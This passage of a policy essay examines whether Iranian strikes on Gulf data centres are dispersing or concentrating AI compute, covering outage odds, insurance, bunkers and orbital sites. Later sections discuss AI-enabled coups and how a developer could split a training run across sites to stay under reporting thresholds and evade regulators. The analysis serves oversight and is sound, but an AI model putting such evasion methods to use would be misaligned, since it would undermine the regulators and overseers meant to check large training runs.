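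These sums assume that sites fail independently, but sites on the same grid or cable don't. Suppose each site still has a 2 per cent chance of an outage, but half a percentage point of that comes from the failure of a shared supply, which takes down all four together.

| Arrangement | All sites out | At least one site out | Two or more of four out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 2% | Not applicable |
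| Four independent sites | 0.000016% | 7.8% | 0.23% |
| Four sites with a shared supply | 0.5% | 6.4% | 0.63% |

When sites share a supply, a total loss is about 30,000 times as likely as it would be if the sites were independent. It is still only a quarter as likely as with a single site, so dispersal keeps some of its value. Training that needs every site loses slightly fewer days with a shared supply than with independent sites, because the failures overlap.

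Real data centres share supplies in ways that a map of their locations doesn't show. The Virginia voltage dips of 2024 affected about 60 data centres at once. Steptoe notes that Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait have few cable routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, so a company with a data centre in each country would still depend mostly on cables through the strait to reach its foreign customers. An enemy can also make several sites fail together by attacking them in the same week, as Amazon's customers found in March.

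### What happened in the Gulf

The first reaction to the war was to delay investment decisions. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*, written nearly three months into the war, reports that Pure Data Centre Group had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East. Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said decisions there were taking longer. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf". According to the article, future data centres there are likely to cost more and take longer to build.

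Some investors kept to their plans throughout. The asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead, according to Soliman. By the autumn, two of the largest American companies were announcing more investment. Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026) carries a Reuters interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about spending that sum in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, partly on cloud and AI infrastructure. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was sustaining all its planned investments. That suggests the $10 billion was at least partly planned already, and it shows that Microsoft stayed in the Gulf, not that the war attracted it.

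Oracle is also adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Nagraj, 2026, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*). The company has become wary of publishing their locations. Secrecy may help protect small sites, but large ones are visible in satellite images.

Oracle also offers "digital embassies", which are generally data centres in one country that hold another country's data under the second country's law. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg for years. A digital embassy protects records that a government can't do without, and losing such records was the worst damage in Bahrain. It does little for the supply of AI chips.

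The largest change is to the UAE's 5 GW campus, which was to cover 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters it would now probably become a network of data centres around the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling, and some underground construction. The review began soon after Iran started firing at Gulf states, so security is the obvious reason. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

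The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is staying at its original site, with some added protection. Its first two buildings, totalling 200 MW, were complete by early December, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). The developer was also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in another emirate, Ajman. It had announced that project before the war, so even in the UAE some of the dispersal is unrelated to Iran.

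Splitting the campus helps most against an attacker with few weapons. The UAE is about the size of Austria, so every site would be within range of Iran and on the same national grid. By Soliman's count, Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles by 6 May, and 403 of them got through. A force that size could hit ten sites as easily as one. The Houthis would find ten sites much harder to hit, and the split would also make the UAE less likely to lose most of its AI compute to a single lucky strike by any attacker.

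### Why builders stayed

Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish for*, attributed the Gulf's appeal before the war to available power and capital, supportive regulation and strong ties with the United States. The strikes removed none of these advantages, but they made the region look much less safe.

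The savings on electricity from building in the Gulf rather than Europe can pay for a lot of protection. The Next Web puts industrial electricity in the Gulf before the war at about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, against $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. At those prices, a campus drawing 1 GW all year would save between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion a year, which is more than the cost of a Patriot battery. But American industrial power is at least as cheap as the Gulf's, so a company that can get a grid connection in Texas would not save on power by accepting the risk of building in the Gulf.

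The source of the capital matters as much. Under many of the agreements, Gulf states provide the money and the American company builds or uses the data centre, according to Soliman. The hyperscaler then risks less of its own capital if a missile hits the site. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has begun to seek outside money and plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The terms those investors ask for would be a better measure of the perceived danger than confident statements from chief executives.

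Washington also has political reasons to continue the projects. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) describes the Gulf states as emerging partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, and says Marco Rubio's tour of the region made the shift unmistakable. If Washington let the projects collapse, it would lose some of the influence it had bargained for. The American Security Project warns that countries may turn to Chinese firms if hosting American-linked data centres makes them targets.

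Soliman goes further, arguing that threatened countries tend to increase their commitment, and cites Taiwan's chip industry, South Korea's heavy industry in the 1970s and Ukraine's arms makers. These are good examples of persistence, but all three countries were protecting industries they considered necessary for survival, and none of them could move, whereas an American cloud company can build elsewhere. Taiwan also offers little reassurance to anyone worried about chokepoints, because fifty years of commitment under threat produced the most concentrated supply in the AI industry.

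### Insurance

Insurers may push companies towards smaller sites whether or not anyone attacks. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. The owner of a $45 billion campus could therefore bear more than $22 billion of a total loss. Insurers limit how much they will risk on one event, so ten separate sites worth $4.5 billion each should be easier to cover. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) lists sceptical insurers as a new difficulty for developers, along with hardware shortages, angry neighbours and permitting delays.

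Separate buildings don't help an insurer much if one storm can hit them all, just as they don't help much if they all depend on the same grid. Rosanes reports that Howden, an insurance broker, found that 20 American locations accounted for about 80 per cent of the data-centre floor space struck by severe tornadoes and hail over ten years.

Sabotage exposes another gap, because many insurance policies pay for lost business only when the insured property is damaged. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, reports that three financial regulators have responded to data-centre outages in three different ways, and none has said who pays when a site goes down. A small group is most likely to succeed by attacking the nearby grid, which leaves the data centre itself undamaged. An owner may therefore have the least insurance against the most likely kind of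 attack, and has to rely on backup power or another site.

War damage is even harder to insure. Ordinary property policies usually exclude it, and Öztürk describes subsea cables as almost entirely uninsured against damage from conflict. Insurers seldom publish their prices for war cover on data centres, so it's hard to tell how far premiums in the Gulf have risen or whether they have changed anyone's choice of site.

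### National plans, bunkers and satellites

Many governments want their own AI data centres, but most of their plans predate the war. In April 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Its main aims were to help European companies compete and to reduce their dependence on foreign computing. Together, the five sites would have had around half the computing power of Colossus 2, so the original plan would have made Europe more resilient without much changing the global distribution of compute.

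The American Security Project lists Norway and Japan among the countries with active or planned Stargate sites. It notes that both face some danger, Norway because it is near Russia and Japan because of nearby territorial disputes. According to The Next Web, OpenAI paused a planned Stargate project in Britain because industrial electricity there costs more than four times as much as in the United States. Britain is much safer from Iranian drones than Abu Dhabi, where the missile threat has not stopped a project. These cases suggest that high electricity prices can hold up a project even in a safer country, but two projects are too few to support a general rule.

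Putting data centres underground is a more direct response to the war. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that the UAE's 5 GW project is among the projects being considered for this. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told CNBC that future facilities might have to be hardened, buried or built outside the country. Old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe already house data centres. But it is hard to get enough electricity into a large underground AI site and enough heat out, and a buried site depends on the grid and cables as much as any other. Burial seems more suitable for military or government records than for most of a 5 GW campus, and the officials considering mountain sites in the UAE reportedly have the most sensitive data in mind.

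Moving computing into orbit would put it out of reach of nearly every weak actor. Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites, in November 2025, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centres. Both plans predate the war, and both companies mainly wanted the sunlight. Google estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Its researchers think orbital data centres could become economical if launch prices fall below about $200 per kilogram, which might happen in the mid-2030s. A broken satellite is hard to repair, and a great power with anti-satellite weapons could still destroy one, so security alone would be a weak reason to pay the extra cost.

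### Which moves were about security

| Move | Effect on location | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UAE splits the later phases of its campus | More sites in the same country | Security |
| Oracle keeps new Gulf locations quiet | None | Security |
| Pure Data Centre Group pauses decisions | Delay in the Middle East | Security |
| Microsoft keeps its Gulf plans | More compute in four Gulf states | Business, with resilience as one aim |
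| OpenAI pauses Stargate UK | Less compute in Britain | Electricity costs |
| American developers leave the old hubs | More sites in the same country | Power and space |
| EU plans gigafactories | More compute in Europe | Industrial policy and independence |
| Google and SpaceX plan orbital computing | Some compute leaves the ground | Solar power |

Only the first row is a clear case of someone moving planned compute because of the war, and that compute stays in the same country. The classification is rough because a company may have several reasons and give the one that sounds best, and executives worried about missile attacks have little to gain from telling investors.

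There is fairly convincing evidence that the threat has changed how people build in the Gulf, with more walls, more sites and fewer published addresses. There is much less evidence that it has changed how compute is divided between countries.

### Who would control AI

If compute did gather in fewer places, fewer people might end up controlling AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy. They worry, among other things, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. A handful of campuses under one government would make exclusive access easier to arrange, especially if officials could restrict outside use on national security grounds.

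But a country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) distinguishes between the country a data centre is in, the country whose company owns it, and the country whose company supplies its chips. A Microsoft data centre in Kuwait full of Nvidia chips would be outside the United States, but its owner and chip supplier would be American. The US government could still stop the supply of new chips, and Microsoft could still refuse a customer.

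As the subsea cable network gained routes, it became more resilient, but control of it became more concentrated. Öztürk reports that four American companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) increased their share of the world's cable capacity from about 10 per cent to more than 70 per cent in a decade. By 2024 they owned all or part of more than 30 long-distance cables, up from one in 2010. AI compute could also spread to more places while control of it becomes more concentrated, since five American companies already own most of it and have the money to build in dozens of countries.

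Dispersal also doesn't necessarily give power to more accountable people. G42 is one of the business interests of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Moving a gigawatt of computing from Texas to Abu Dhabi makes AI less dependent on one government but gives more of it to a ruling family that voters can't remove. Several independent owners, whom courts and legislatures could inspect, would probably do more to reduce the danger of a small group seizing power than the same owners in more places would.

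### Theft and oversight

Every site that runs a model needs a copy of it, and a thief needs to steal only one. The risk of theft therefore rises with the number of sites, as in the least favourable column of the outage table. If each site had a 2 per cent chance a year of having its copy stolen, a company with four sites would face a 7.8 per cent annual chance of at least one theft. An outage is temporary, but a company can't get a stolen model back from everyone who has copied it.

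More sites also mean more staff with access. The American Security Project cites surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders, and notes that the United States has no general federal rule requiring background checks for AI data centre workers. The number of sites matters less if a hacker breaks into the company's central network. A company can keep its newest models at a few well-guarded campuses and run only older ones at its other sites, which gives most users a reliable service without putting its most dangerous models in every building.

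Dispersing computing could also make AI harder for governments to oversee. Large training runs are easier to regulate than most software because they need huge numbers of chips, and a gigawatt campus is hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), by Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan, examines what happens if a run no longer needs one campus. It distinguishes distributed training over several clusters from decentralised training by many volunteers, two approaches that policymakers often confuse. Both could make a run harder to detect and shut down, and a developer might divide its work to keep each part below a reporting threshold.

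If a developer divided a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about the size of a recent frontier model's, equally among 20 sites, each site would perform 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in total, so dividing the run wouldn't change the developer's legal duties. But an inspector or cloud provider who saw only one site would see half that many calculations and might have no reason to ask about the others.

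Methods that protect training from sabotage would also protect it from regulators. Software that lets a training run continue without one of its sites works the same way whether a missile, a storm or a court order closed the site. Such software would also weaken the threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a rival would have to stop many sites at nearly the same time to halt the run.

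Oversight would be harder, but probably not impossible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower protection. Most of these could work at small sites as well as large ones, though the total cost would be higher. Kryś, Sharma and Egan think export controls would also remain useful, since a training run spread across many sites still needs the chips.

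The rules determine how small a site must be to escape attention. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold low enough to cover a single well-equipped room. Oversight limited to the biggest campuses already misses a lot, since Epoch AI's data on large sites cover less than half the world's AI compute.

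Secret training spread across many sites looks like a modest danger for now, because models trained over the internet are far smaller than frontier models and the companies with enough chips for a frontier run are easy to identify. The danger would grow if a developer could hide a large run by splitting it across loosely linked sites without making the model worse.

### What would settle the direction

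Nine months is too short to see where compute is going. A large campus takes years to plan and build, so companies committed to most of the sites opening in 2026 and 2027 before the first drone hit an Amazon facility. Announcements come sooner but are less reliable, since companies can quietly cancel the projects.

The most useful evidence would be a public record of every large AI site, kept for at least five years. It would list when the owner chose the location, the planned and finished capacity, who paid, who uses the chips, and the reasons given at the time. It would have to include projects that companies moved, shrank or dropped, because those are most likely to show an effect of the threat. Researchers could then compare the Gulf with safer places that have similar power prices and access to capital, which would help separate fear of attack from other reasons for these decisions.

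Two figures would be especially useful for judging whether the threat is concentrating or dispersing compute. The first is the United States' share of the AI compute added since 2022, which is about 72 per cent. If that share rose while electricity there stayed scarce, and owners who left other countries gave security as their reason, the threat would probably be concentrating compute. The second is the size of the largest site, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If companies that could get the power for a bigger campus began to build several smaller ones, on separate grids and far enough apart to fail independently, that would be good evidence of dispersal for resilience. Stated reasons would need checking against contracts, insurance terms and board papers, since G42 and Reuters' sources have given rather different accounts of the same campus.
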